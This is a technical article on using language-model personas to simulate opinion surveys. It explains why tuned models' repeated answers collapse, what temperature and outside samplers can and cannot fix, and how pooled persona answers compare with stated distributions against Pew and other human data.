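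This remedy would be awkward for a simulated survey because the calls have to run one after another, which is slow, and each persona's answer depends on the answers before it. If 40 personas have said yes in the councillor case, the model may answer no for the next one to balance the count, whoever that persona is. The total could then be accurate even though the wrong personas said no.

### Random numbers from outside the model

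Gu and colleagues also tried putting a random number in the prompt. In one example, the model was given the number 0.639 and had to choose among seven equally likely colours. It multiplied the number by 7, rounded the result down to 4 and, counting from zero, chose the fifth colour in the list. This is essentially the algorithm that failed with GPT-4o, except that the random number comes from the prompt.

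With this help, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) passed the goodness-of-fit test on the digits 0 to 9. Those with at least 8 billion also passed on the normal distribution, which takes harder arithmetic. On the digits, all four models that passed had the same p-value, 0.23, as one would expect if they applied the same rule to the same supplied numbers. Models can thus understand a target distribution and convert a random number into an answer that fits it, but they can't reliably produce the random number themselves.

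Gu and colleagues found that when a model runs code to generate random numbers, separate calls can return the same result. A random-number generator starts from a value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers. The models usually didn't set a seed in their code, and the system that ran the code seems to have started from the same one in every call. Telling the models to set the seed from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction. Calls made at almost the same moment could still produce biased results. A generator that keeps running between calls, outside the model, avoids these problems.

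Xiao and colleagues used outside randomness differently. An ordinary program flips a fair coin that gives 1 or 0, and the model accepts or rejects the result. The program flips again after each rejection. For a target of 70% ones, the model should accept every 1 and three-sevenths of the 0s. This method cut Llama's average error from 0.20 to 0.06, and across the four models it cut the error by more than half in most cases. It still requires some randomness from the model, because accepting three-sevenths of the 0s is a biased coin flip. A completely collapsed model that rejected every 0 would return 100% ones, just as before.

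The most reliable method is to have the model state the probabilities and an outside program do all the sampling. Meister and colleagues recommend an outside sampler for models whose stated distributions are much better than their samples. In the councillor case, if the model states 61% yes, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1 for each simulated respondent and records a yes if the number is 0.61 or lower. If the model gives a separate percentage for each persona, the program can use those instead.

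Drawing answers this way adds sampling noise but no information about public opinion, so it is worth doing only when the researcher needs individual answers. Even then, drawing the answer to each question separately would lose the correlations between a person's answers, unless the program also has information about those correlations.

The persona list should also come from a program. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to describe a person wearing a coat, using 1,000 separate calls per model, and included the US census shares for gender and ethnicity in the prompt. Of the people GPT-4o described, 75% were men and none were Hispanic, compared with census shares of 49.5% and 20%. Of the people Llama 4 described, 97% were women. A researcher who let either model generate a "representative" population would start the survey with the wrong weights.

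### Whether the task is too easy, and what it leaves out

Stating the distribution is largely trivial here, because the prompt contains the numbers 0.7 and 0.3 and the model only has to write them down again. The near-zero error of the stated probabilities is therefore not evidence of any knowledge. Jang and colleagues accept that describing is the easier task, but argue that survey simulations rely on the harder one.

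The objection also doesn't explain why the single draws fail. In the list experiment, the prompt gives the same target and asks for the same kind of output whether the list has one item or twenty. Lists of twenty come out in nearly the right proportions but lists of one don't, so the model can do more with the numbers than copy them. Xiao and colleagues tested understanding another way, by showing Llama 3.1 70B sets of 100 coin flips and asking whether each set came from a coin with a given probability. Llama was mostly right about flips from an ordinary program, but it often failed to recognise the probability it had been aiming for in flips it had generated itself.

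The objection does limit what we can conclude from the size of the gap. With GPT-4o, the errors were 0.52 for plain single draws and 0.03 for stated probabilities, but we shouldn't expect a seventeenfold difference on opinion questions. The prompt for an opinion question contains no figure to copy, so the stated distribution includes the model's errors about the public. A model that perfectly repeats "70%" from the prompt may still put support for the assistant in the councillor case at 80%.

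The coin experiments may also exaggerate the harm to persona sampling. All 200 calls for a coin use the same prompt, so a model that always answers a given prompt the same way will give 200 identical answers. Personas have different prompts, so their answers can still differ and their pooled share can be close to the truth, as in the earlier example of personas that always gave their likelier answer.

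Finally, the bus driver prompt, unlike a coin prompt, doesn't explicitly ask for randomness, so the model breaks no instruction if she gives the same answer in every call. Her answers also may not be as concentrated as the coin flips, because the 70/30 instruction itself made GPT-4o's probabilities more lopsided. The variation in a persona's answers therefore has to be measured on opinion questions.

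## Why repeated answers collapse and what temperature can change

On opinion questions, a persona's answers vary only a little more than GPT-4o's did on the artificial targets. Jang and colleagues chose 20 Pew questions and five personas for each, and collected 50 answers for each of the 100 question-persona pairs. In 57 pairs all 50 answers were the same, and in 80 pairs one answer came up more than 90% of the time. Entropy, which is 0 when all answers are identical and highest when every option is equally common, averaged 9% of its maximum.

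Whether raising the temperature keeps repeated answers from collapsing depends on how lopsided the probabilities are before sampling, and training determines that.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Jang and colleagues compared three open base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They used the five targets from their prompt experiment, with 200 calls per target. The figures are average total variation distances from the target:

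| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A model that always gave one of the most likely answers would score 0.54, so the tuned Qwen2.5 has collapsed completely. The base models aren't reliable samplers either, as all three had errors of 0.30 or more on both uneven five-option targets. Tuning helped in one case, lowering Llama's error on the 70/30 target from 0.15 to 0.02.

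The two kinds of model got different prompts, which weakens this comparison. Base models often fail to follow an instruction without examples, so Jang and colleagues showed them three worked examples first, but gave the tuned models only the request. The examples could have made the base models' answers more varied.

In a second experiment, Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the three-example prompt throughout and changing only the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, scaled the difference, and added it to the base model's weights. A scaling factor of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 changes the weights 25% more than tuning did.

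| Fraction of the tuning update | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B: error | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| OLMo-2 7B: probability of the top answer | 0.395 | 0.404 | 0.431 | 0.456 | 0.477 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: error | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: probability of the top answer | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.849 | 0.947 |

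This is good evidence that the change in weights causes the collapse, because nothing else differs between the columns. The prompt also mattered somewhat. The tuned Qwen2.5 had an error of 0.459 with the three examples and 0.540 with the ordinary chat prompt.

More training doesn't cause collapse by itself. Qwen2.5-Coder is the same base model trained on trillions more tokens of non-instruction text, and its error was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203. Collapse seems to come from training a model to respond to requests.

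The developers of OLMo-2 released a copy of the model after each stage of its training, so Jang and colleagues could measure the error as it grew:

- Base model: 0.236
- After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies: 0.321
- After preference training, which makes the better-rated reply in each pair more likely: 0.411
- After reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check: 0.442

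Each stage builds on the previous one, so these figures don't show what any stage would do alone. The last stage added only 0.031, possibly because the earlier stages had left less to damage.

Gu and colleagues found the same difference in the option probabilities themselves. They asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, turned off the written reasoning before the answer, and read the probability of each digit. The tuned Qwen3-8B put 97% of its probability on two digits, and OLMo3-7B-Think put 69% on the digit 3. In the base versions of both models, every digit had between about 5% and 14%. The total variation distances from a uniform distribution come to 0.77 and 0.65 for the tuned models and 0.12 and 0.11 for the base models.

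All the models in these comparisons have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Jang and colleagues found no equally clean pairs at 70 billion parameters or more, so applying the findings about tuning to large models is an extrapolation. Large tuned models also show the collapse, but GPT-5.4's milder results on the same targets suggest that its severity varies.

Tuning doesn't damage a model's ability to write a list of answers in roughly the right proportions. When Jang and colleagues asked both versions of Llama 3.1 8B for lists of twenty draws, the average error was 0.08 for the base model and 0.06 for the tuned one, even though tuning had made the single draws worse.

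### Familiar answers and single best answers

One explanation is that the people who rate replies systematically favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Verbalized Sampling*, where they call the habit typicality bias, trace it to established findings in cognitive psychology, and report finding it in preference datasets. A model trained on such ratings learns to give the most typical reply, even where a less typical one is just as good.

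The usual formula for preference training shows how this would lead to collapse. Training raises the average reward but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and the best compromise is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the reward consists of the reply's quality plus a bonus for familiarity, equal to α times the logarithm of the old probability. For two replies of equal quality, the formula then reduces to

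new odds = (old odds)^(1 + α/β).

In the councillor case, suppose a base model gives yes and no the correct probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42, or odds of 1.38 to 1. If α/β is 4, the new odds are 1.38 to the fifth power, or about 5 to 1, and the split becomes 83/17. If α/β is 9, the split becomes 96/4. This happens even though neither answer is better and the raters never expressed a view on the councillor.

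Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias in the raters' preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of those preferences would preserve it.

A second explanation, which doesn't require biased raters, is that most training rewards each reply separately, so a model earns the highest average reward by always giving the highest-scoring reply. If yes earns 0.8 and no earns 0.7, a model that splits its answers 58/42 averages 0.758, while one that always says yes gets 0.8. The penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it. Jang and colleagues suspect this mechanism but didn't test it.

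The two explanations are compatible, but typicality bias in preference ratings can't be the only cause. According to its public description, Mistral 7B v0.3 had supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet tuning raised its error by about 0.26. OLMo-2's error also rose during supervised fine-tuning, before the preference stage began.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to cause collapse. It pushes the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the examples, so a model trained on 58 yeses and 42 noes to the same question would learn something close to 58/42. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models' answers can be too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to the target in both cases. Collapse more likely comes from ordinary instruction data, which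 typically pairs each request with one reply and so trains the model to respond as if each request had only one answer.

It is also unclear how far typicality bias explains collapse on survey questions. Raters mostly compare passages of prose, whereas a persona chooses between A and B. A preference for familiar prose might carry over to choosing a letter. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models on ratings with and without the bias, then giving them the same poll.

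### Questions on which people agree

Collapse does little harm when nearly everyone agrees. If 95% of the panel had sided with the assistant, a model that always said yes would have an error of 0.05, while one that answered 70/30 would have an error of 0.25. With the real split of 58/42, the errors would be 0.42 and 0.12. Tuning should therefore reduce error on questions with a consensus and increase it on divisive ones.

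In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets, which include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. A model scores 100 if it matches the distribution of human answers perfectly, and 0 if it does no better than giving every option an equal share. Instruction tuning raised scores on questions where people mostly agreed and lowered them where people were divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to tuned models following instructions better, which helps, but giving less varied answers, which hurts.

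However, the comparison changes both the type of model and the method. Hu and colleagues used option probabilities for the base models and stated distributions for the tuned ones, because each type does best with that method. Their results therefore don't measure how tuning affects repeated answers. They do suggest that tuning may also make the percentages a model writes out too one-sided, so direct elicitation may not avoid the problem entirely.

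The overall effect of tuning depended on model size. Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, tuned versions generally scored higher. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, scored 27.6 with tuning and 13.3 without. Among smaller models, tuned versions tended to score lower, and the tuned OLMo-2 7B scored −21.4, much worse than equal shares. Jang and colleagues tested only base and tuned pairs in the smaller range. This is another reason not to assume that the 0.15 to 0.34 increases in error would be the same in a large model, although SimBench measures something different.

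### Changing the training

If training causes the collapse, the most direct remedy is to change the training. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes models on tasks with many valid outputs. The test tasks came from different data sources than the training tasks. In 9 of 15 comparisons, the resulting model was better calibrated than both the base model and the ordinary tuned version, meaning its probabilities came closest to how often each answer was right. Among the Gemma and Qwen models, ordinary tuning made calibration worse in all ten comparisons.

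The method mostly restores abilities that base models already have. When the prompt contained examples of the desired behaviour, the new models matched the base models' accuracy on multiple-choice tasks in 10 of 15 comparisons, exceeded it in three and fell short in two. A survey researcher would get a model that adapts to examples about as well as the base model and may be easier to instruct.

Other methods aim for variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data methods, describes DivPO, which keeps good but rare replies when selecting training data, and CRPO, which adds rewards for novelty and surprise. These methods could make stories more varied, but an opinion poll needs the right proportions. A reward for unusual answers would raise the share of "no" answers whether the true share was 42% or 2%.

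Jang and colleagues propose three changes that fit polls better, though they haven't tried them:

- When an instruction specifies a distribution, training should reward the model for matching it.
- Rewards should apply to groups of answers. A hundred answers that split 58/42 would then earn more than a hundred yeses.
- Developers should test models with repeated calls, because a test that looks at one answer per question can't detect collapse.

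The third takes the fewest resources, and users could at least learn from it how serious the problem is in a new model. Someone who only rents access to a commercial model usually can't retrain it in these ways and can only change the settings that the interface offers.

### What the temperature formula can do

Temperature T changes each token's probability p(x) to

p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T), summed over all tokens y.

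With two answers, only the gap between them matters, measured as the difference between the natural logarithms of their probabilities. The unit is called a nat. A gap of g nats means that the first answer is e^g times as likely as the second, and temperature divides the gap by T. To get a particular split, one therefore needs

T = g / ln(desired odds).

A gap of 14 nats in log-probability between two answers makes one about 1.2 million times as likely as the other. Turning that into a 70/30 split takes a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3) = 14 / 0.847, or about 16.5, but interfaces usually allow a maximum of 2.

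The table shows how often the less likely of two answers would appear:

| Gap | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 16.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 27% | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| 4 nats | 1.8% | 6.5% | 12% | 44% |
| 14 nats | 0.0001% | 0.009% | 0.09% | 30% |

Within its usual range, temperature has a noticeable effect if the top two answers are a few nats apart in log-probability, but almost none if they are 14 nats apart. At a temperature of 2, a hundred personas with a 14-nat gap would probably still all give the same answer.

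The right temperature also varies from question to question. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's top two answers to the artificial targets differed in log probability by 3.75 nats for the 50/30/20 target, 14.75 for the 70/30 target, and more than 16 for a target whose top two answers should have had 40% and 30%. Correcting the ratio of the top two answers would take temperatures of about 7, 17 and 56. With real opinion questions, the researcher doesn't know the correct ratio, so can't calculate the temperature this way.

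Even without a limit, temperature couldn't correct every error, because it never changes how the options rank by probability. If the model considers "no" more likely than "yes" in the councillor case, raising the temperature can bring the split close to 50/50 but can't make "yes" the likelier answer. For the target that called for only 1s and 5s in equal numbers, a temperature high enough to even out the 1s and 5s would also produce unwanted 2s, 3s and 4s.

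Higher temperatures also shrink the differences between groups of personas. Suppose one group leans towards yes by 2 nats and another leans towards no by 2 nats. At a temperature of 1, the first group says yes 88% of the time and the second 12%, a difference of 76 points. At a temperature of 2, they say yes 73% and 27% of the time, a difference of 46 points. This is an improvement if the model exaggerates the differences between groups. Otherwise it makes the group results worse, though it may improve the total.

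Temperature also affects tokens that aren't answers. If a model's vocabulary had 100,000 other tokens, each 30 nats less likely than the top answer, they would almost never appear at a temperature of 1. At 16.5, each would be about 16% as likely as the top answer, and together they would be more than 10,000 times as likely as the two valid answers combined. The model would produce gibberish long before the answers reached a 70/30 split. Limiting the number of eligible tokens reduces this problem, but many of the remaining tokens can still be wrong.

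### What happened when researchers raised it

The experiments agree with these calculations. Gu and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and found that the models' random digits failed the goodness-of-fit test at every setting. Qwen3-8B still favoured 5 and 7 at a temperature of 2, although less strongly than at 0.2. For the normal distribution, the highest p-value was 0.00000007, at a temperature of 1.8. They then tried temperatures of 2.5, 3, 4, 5 and 10, but the samples still failed. At these temperatures, the models often didn't put the number where the prompt specified, and they produced enormous numbers more often.

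These models also reason in writing before they answer, which further limits what temperature can do. Gu and colleagues note that the reasoning may already have reached a number, which the final token then repeats. In that case, temperature affects the answer only by changing the wording of the reasoning and has no direct link to the probabilities of the answers.

Jang and colleagues ran GPT-4o with 100 personas on 13 Pew opinion questions at four temperatures. The average distance from the survey results was 0.490 at 0.7, 0.479 at 1.0, 0.471 at 1.3 and 0.463 at 1.5. Raising the temperature helped, but by less than 0.03 across the whole range. In a separate run at 1.5 with repeated calls, the average entropy of a persona's answers rose by 0.069 nats from 0.145, and the distance fell by 0.015. When they varied top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens from the draw, the distance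 stayed between 0.482 and 0.493, which isn't surprising, since leaving tokens out can't add variety.

Özkan reports that temperature had no effect in his simulations of the Turkish population, where the spread ratio stayed near 0.5 at settings from 0.3 to 1.3. He does not give figures for each setting, so the result does not rule out a small upward trend like the one in Jang and colleagues' data.

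The most favourable results come from Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, judge whether texts were abusive or offensive, with ten calls per text and no demographic personas. They compared its answers with the votes of human annotators on 101 texts from each of three datasets. The figures are total variation distances:

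| Dataset | Texts with unanimous annotators | T near 0 | T = 0.8 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with chatbots | 86% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Posts about Brexit | 69% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Posts on several topics | 42% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The highest temperature helped most where annotators disagreed most, and made results worse where they nearly always agreed, as one would expect if raising the temperature adds variety regardless of how much people disagree. A researcher who uses one temperature for a whole questionnaire will improve the results on some questions at the expense of others.

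Pavlovic and Poesio also found that repeated answers were more accurate than stated distributions on all three datasets, where errors ranged from 0.20 to 0.36. Much of this advantage again comes from texts on which the annotators were unanimous. GPT-3.5's repeated answers were usually unanimous too, while its stated percentages gave some weight to other labels even in clear cases. Each text had only a few annotators, sometimes just two, so a larger panel would probably have disagreed on some of these texts.

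### Rescaling the probabilities afterwards

A researcher who can read the option log-probabilities doesn't have to raise the temperature during the call. They can instead apply the same formula to the saved probabilities of the answer letters alone. This avoids both the gibberish and the upper limit of 2 on temperature.

Meister and colleagues tried this on opinion surveys and ratings of books. Equal shares for all options would have had an error of 0.363.

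| Model | Original log-probabilities | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 |

GPT-4's error fell by half. Its original probabilities were much less accurate than giving every option an equal share, but they evidently contained information about the options' order and relative strength. This fits the idea that training mainly exaggerates existing differences. If typicality bias raised all the odds to the same power, as in the formula above, dividing the gaps by that power would reverse the distortion exactly.

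But these figures are a best case, because Meister and colleagues chose the temperature that brought the probabilities closest to the true human answers, separately for each dataset and each way of describing the group. Someone predicting the result of a new poll doesn't have those answers, and would have to borrow a temperature from older questions and hope it suits the new ones. Even with the best temperature, GPT-4's rescaled probabilities were less accurate than its stated distributions, which had an error of 0.229.

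Llama's result is harder to interpret. A very high temperature turns any set of nonzero probabilities into equal shares, so a full search should never end with an error above 0.363, but Llama's was 0.469. On the questions from international surveys, rescaling even raised its error from 0.455 to 0.491, although a temperature of 1 would have left it unchanged. The search may have covered only a limited range of temperatures, or some options may have had no recorded probability, which would keep them at zero at any temperature. Either way, Llama's probabilities may still contain useful information that this procedure failed to extract.

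Temperature can do more than the sweeps suggest, but mainly for researchers who have the log-probabilities and human answers to similar questions. It does very little for a strongly collapsed model used through an ordinary interface.

### Is the variety lost within personas or between them?

Jang and colleagues and Özkan both find too little variety in the pooled answers. Jang and colleagues attribute this to each persona giving the same answer repeatedly. Özkan argues that the personas are too much alike, and that raising the temperature doesn't fix this because it only varies the answers within each persona.

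Both explanations predict Özkan's temperature result, so it can't show which one is right. If every persona had a gap of 14 nats between its top two answers, changing the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 would have no visible effect, whether or not the personas were similar.

The shortfall is probably too large to come only from lost differences between personas. A spread ratio of 0.5 means the simulated variance is a quarter of the human variance. In the European survey that Suchecki and Florès used, about 19% of the human variance lay between personas and 81% within them. If a model lost all the variance between personas but kept the rest, its spread ratio would be √0.81, or 0.90. If it lost only the variance within personas, the ratio would be √0.19, or 0.44. Losing the differences between personas could produce a ratio of 0.5 only if the descriptions explained at least 75% of the human variance.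 Özkan used other questions and descriptions, but 75% would be extraordinarily high for attitudes.

Part of the disagreement may be about whether a persona stands for one person or for everyone who fits a description. In Özkan's data, 77% of participants had a set of values that nobody else shared. If each of his characters represents one such participant, nearly all the variety should come from differences between characters, and it isn't a problem if a character repeats its answer.

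How similar the personas' answers are also seems to depend on the question. Özkan tested 16 scenarios with 25 characters at a time and found that the answers were most concentrated when one option looked like the obviously correct choice. The total variation distance between the answers of different population segments was 0.11 in those scenarios and 0.37 in scenarios where the choice involved a trade-off that depended on values or budget. In Jang and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's Democratic and Republican personas gave significantly different answers on 27 of 50 questions, and all personas gave the same answer on only six.

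Neither study can measure both kinds of variety properly. Özkan's characters each made only one choice per scenario, so we can't tell whether they would have repeated it. Jang and colleagues repeated each call 50 times but used only five personas per question, too few to measure how much personas differ.

To settle this, one could build personas from several hundred real survey participants and ask every persona the same questions perhaps twenty times. The spread of each persona's repeated answers gives the variance within personas, and the spread of the personas' averages gives the variance between them. One would then compare both with the human figures, estimated by predicting the participants' real answers from the persona descriptions. If the within-persona variance is too low and the between-persona variance is about right, Jang and colleagues' explanation holds. The reverse result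 would support Özkan.

The closest existing data come from Suchecki and Florès, who repeatedly ran a survey on personas simulated with GPT-5-mini. Each persona's answers varied too little from run to run, while the differences between personas were larger than in real life. The test is worth repeating on questions with one socially approved answer, where Özkan found the strongest agreement among his characters.

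## Head-to-head comparisons with human survey and game data

Varied answers from a model are neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate pooled shares. Researchers have to compare both procedures with human answers to the same questions to find out which is more accurate.

### One prompt per group

Meister and colleagues, who named the knowledge-to-simulation gap, used three sets of human answers:

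- 100 Pew questions, sampled from 500 on which American groups often disagree, with separate results for Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people.
- 100 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's global survey on which countries disagree strongly. In Pakistan, for example, 95% called drinking alcohol morally unacceptable, compared with 6% in Japan.
- Ratings of 235 books. For each book they were shown, 346 crowd workers read a summary and said on a four-point scale how likely they were to read it. The results cover men, women, Democrats and Republicans.

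The five models all date from 2024 or earlier: GPT-3.5, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 70B, and Anthropic's Haiku and Opus. One version of the prompt only named the group, and the other also showed the group's real answers to five similar questions. The table gives total variation distances, averaged over both versions and all three sets of questions. Anthropic's interface doesn't provide log-probabilities.

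| Model | Stated distribution | Listed samples | Option log-probabilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 35% |
| Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 9% |
| Equal shares for all options | 0.363 | | | |

For GPT-4, the gap is 0.278 / 0.229 − 1 = 0.21, so its lists had 21% more error than its stated distributions. GPT-3.5 has the smallest gap, mainly because its stated distributions were the least accurate. Its lists were worse than GPT-4's, so a small gap doesn't mean a model samples well. Part of the gap may come from the lists being short, because thirty answers give only a coarse estimate.

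The log-probabilities of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama were all less accurate than assigning an equal share to each answer. A researcher who had measured the models only this way would have concluded that they had almost no information about the groups.

The averages hide large differences between the three sets. These are GPT-4's results:

| Questions | Equal shares | Stated, group named | Stated, with five real results | Lists, group named | Lists, with five real results |
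|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American opinion | 0.381 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.238 | 0.204 |
| International opinion | 0.486 | 0.319 | 0.237 | 0.378 | 0.341 |
| Books | 0.223 | 0.248 | 0.208 | 0.264 | 0.243 |

On American opinion, GPT-4's stated distributions had less than half the error of assuming equal shares for every answer. On books, they did worse than equal shares when the prompt only named the group, and slightly better when it included real results. The book data are noisy because each group supplied only about 18 ratings per book. The shares among 18 people drawn from an evenly divided group would differ from the group's true shares by about 0.16 on average. Even a perfect forecast would therefore have an error of about 0.16, not far below the 0.223 for equal shares.

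Meister and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble with questions that have no obvious link to politics or culture. In the councillor case, people's views on whether an assistant should give out an address may depend on their party about as loosely as their taste in books does. The good results on contentious Pew questions may therefore not carry over to this case.

The five real survey results given as examples helped most on the international questions, where they cut the error of GPT-4's stated distributions by a quarter. Opus gained most on American opinion, where its error fell from 0.238 to 0.146, the lowest in the benchmark. The researchers chose the examples from the ten most similar questions, keeping the five with the most distinct results, which made it harder for a model to succeed by copying. A researcher who already has survey results on related questions can get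 this improvement with little extra work.

The book ratings suggest one reason the examples help. When the prompt only named the group, the five models estimated on average that 25% of Democrats would be very likely to read a book and 13% very unlikely. The real shares were 12% and 33%. The models had exaggerated a stereotype of Democrats as keen readers, and including real results as examples removed much of the exaggeration.

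None of this tested persona sampling as most researchers practise it, because the prompts asked for an answer from "a group of Democrats" and the researchers never pooled answers from separately sampled individuals. Jang and colleagues nevertheless cite the benchmark as evidence that description beats "aggregating per-call samples". The log-probabilities partly support that reading, because they indicate what repeated calls with the same prompt would return. But each persona has its own prompt, which could restore some variety, so the 0.550 for GPT-4's log-probabilities can't be used to estimate the error from pooling personas.

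### Crowd workers as a baseline

A model's low error is easier to interpret when compared with ordinary people's error on the same task. Meister and colleagues had crowd workers estimate the same distributions for the American opinion questions and the books, collecting four estimates per question. They left out the international questions because good estimates would have required people who knew each country well.

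The crowd workers' estimates had an average error of 0.250, and giving every answer an equal share would have produced an error of about 0.302. The error for GPT-4's stated distributions was 0.204, compared with 0.219 for Opus, 0.225 for Llama and 0.235 for Haiku. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than the crowd workers, at 0.259. GPT-4 also beat the crowd workers when it used the weaker procedure of producing lists, with an error of 0.237.

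People were not clearly better at estimating the views of their own group than those of the opposite group. Given only the group's name, crowd workers had an error of 0.297 on American opinion for their own group and 0.322 for the opposite group. On books, they did slightly worse for their own group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Meister and colleagues don't consider the models' lead much of an achievement. Earlier research had found that Americans are bad at estimating what the other party thinks, and such guesses are no substitute for a poll. The crowd workers were also mostly Democrats, not pollsters by profession. It would be fairer to compare a model's stated distribution with an estimate from a survey researcher who has access to past results, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

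### A hundred personas per question

Jang and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 Pew questions with five-point scales, which they chose by a rule fixed in advance. They put each question to GPT-4o once for each of 100 personas, then asked it directly for the population's percentages, once per question and without a persona. The 10,000 persona answers had an average error of 0.46, while the 100 stated distributions had an average error of 0.22. An error of 0.46 means that almost half of the simulated answers would have to change for the pooled shares to match Pew's. Sampling error can explain little of this, because 100 random draws over five options would be off by at most about 0.08 on average.

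The result for stated distributions doesn't depend on one particular prompt. The wording from *Verbalized Sampling* gave an error of 0.23, and the difference from the earlier result could be due to chance.

Three small open models gave similar results. Jang and colleagues also asked these models 24 Pew questions with two to four options, again using 100 personas per question.

| Model | Pooled, five-point scale | Stated, five-point scale | Pooled, 2–4 options | Stated, 2–4 options |
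|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.22 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.436 | 0.293 | 0.254 | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.299 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.465 | 0.240 | 0.362 | 0.202 |

The stated distributions were significantly more accurate in every comparison, but their lead was much smaller on yes/no questions. Averaged over the three open models, the errors by number of options were:

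| Options | Pooled personas | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.372 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.215 |

The question in the councillor case has two options. On the eight two-option questions, the pooled share was off by about 17 or 18 points and the stated share by about 14, so neither would be much use for telling a 58% majority from an even split. With so few questions, the 4-point difference could easily change with another eight.

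Small models sometimes can't state a distribution. Of the 100 five-point questions, Qwen2.5 returned one for only 82 and Llama for 96, and the averages for direct elicitation exclude the questions without one. Meister and colleagues had the same trouble with older models. Llama 2 7B, for example, followed the instructions for percentages 52% of the time and those for lists 10%. A persona only has to return one letter or digit, so persona sampling may still work with a model that can't fill in a table of percentages.

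### Possible explanations for the personas' errors

Jang and colleagues found a pooled error of 0.484 even when they used profiles of the people who had answered each question. This was 0.269 more than the error of the stated distributions, so simulating the wrong people is unlikely to be the only reason the personas did worse.

Direct elicitation was more accurate even on questions that GPT-4o knew less well. Jang and colleagues looked at the 25 questions on which the model's stated distributions were worst, a selection that favours persona sampling. The pooled error on these questions was still higher, at 0.494 compared with 0.339 for the stated distributions. Across all 100 questions, the two errors had a correlation of only 0.008, so a model's accuracy in describing the answers to a question gives a researcher no reason to trust its personas on that question.

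Lack of variety is only part of the explanation. The answer never changed in 57 of the 100 question-persona pairs described earlier, but personas did only slightly better on questions where the public mostly agrees, even though lack of variety does little harm there. Jang and colleagues labelled each question by how divided Pew's respondents were, and the average persona error works out at 0.45 on the 58 less divided questions and 0.47 on the 42 more divided ones.

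The personas must therefore often have given the same answer, one that few real people gave. On one of the less divided questions, the error was 0.874, so the simulated and real distributions overlapped by only 13%. A method that adds variety could help by moving some responses to other answers, but it wouldn't correct the model's estimate of what most people think. These questions were less divided only relative to the others, and some may still have split the public considerably.

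One of the main reasons to use personas is to estimate differences between groups, but these estimates were only moderately accurate. On 25 questions with enough answers from both parties, Jang and colleagues compared the gap between Democratic and Republican personas with the gap in Pew's data. The two gaps had the same sign on 64% of the questions, compared with an average of 50% for guessing. Their correlation was 0.57, so the personas contained some information about party differences, although their estimates of overall shares were poor.

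GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the newest of the three open models came out in 2025. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and other newer models on artificial distributions but not on the Pew questions. GPT-5.4's answers were less collapsed than GPT-4o's in those tests, so its personas might also do better on opinion questions. The advantage of direct elicitation could then be smaller than 0.24, unless newer models are also better at stating distributions.

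### Turkish values and invented scenarios

Özkan compared the procedures outside the United States and with newer models. He invented four scenarios, each with several possible reactions, and used Qwen3.6-35B, an open Alibaba model, for both procedures. For the stated distribution, he averaged the percentages the model gave in three calls. For persona sampling, he drew 40 characters from a pool based on 2,414 Turkish participants in the World Values Survey and had each choose one reaction. He did this five times per scenario.

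The total variation distance between the two results averaged 0.437. The most popular option received 36% in the stated distributions and 69% in the pooled ones. The same experiment with GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese developer, gave a distance of 0.418.

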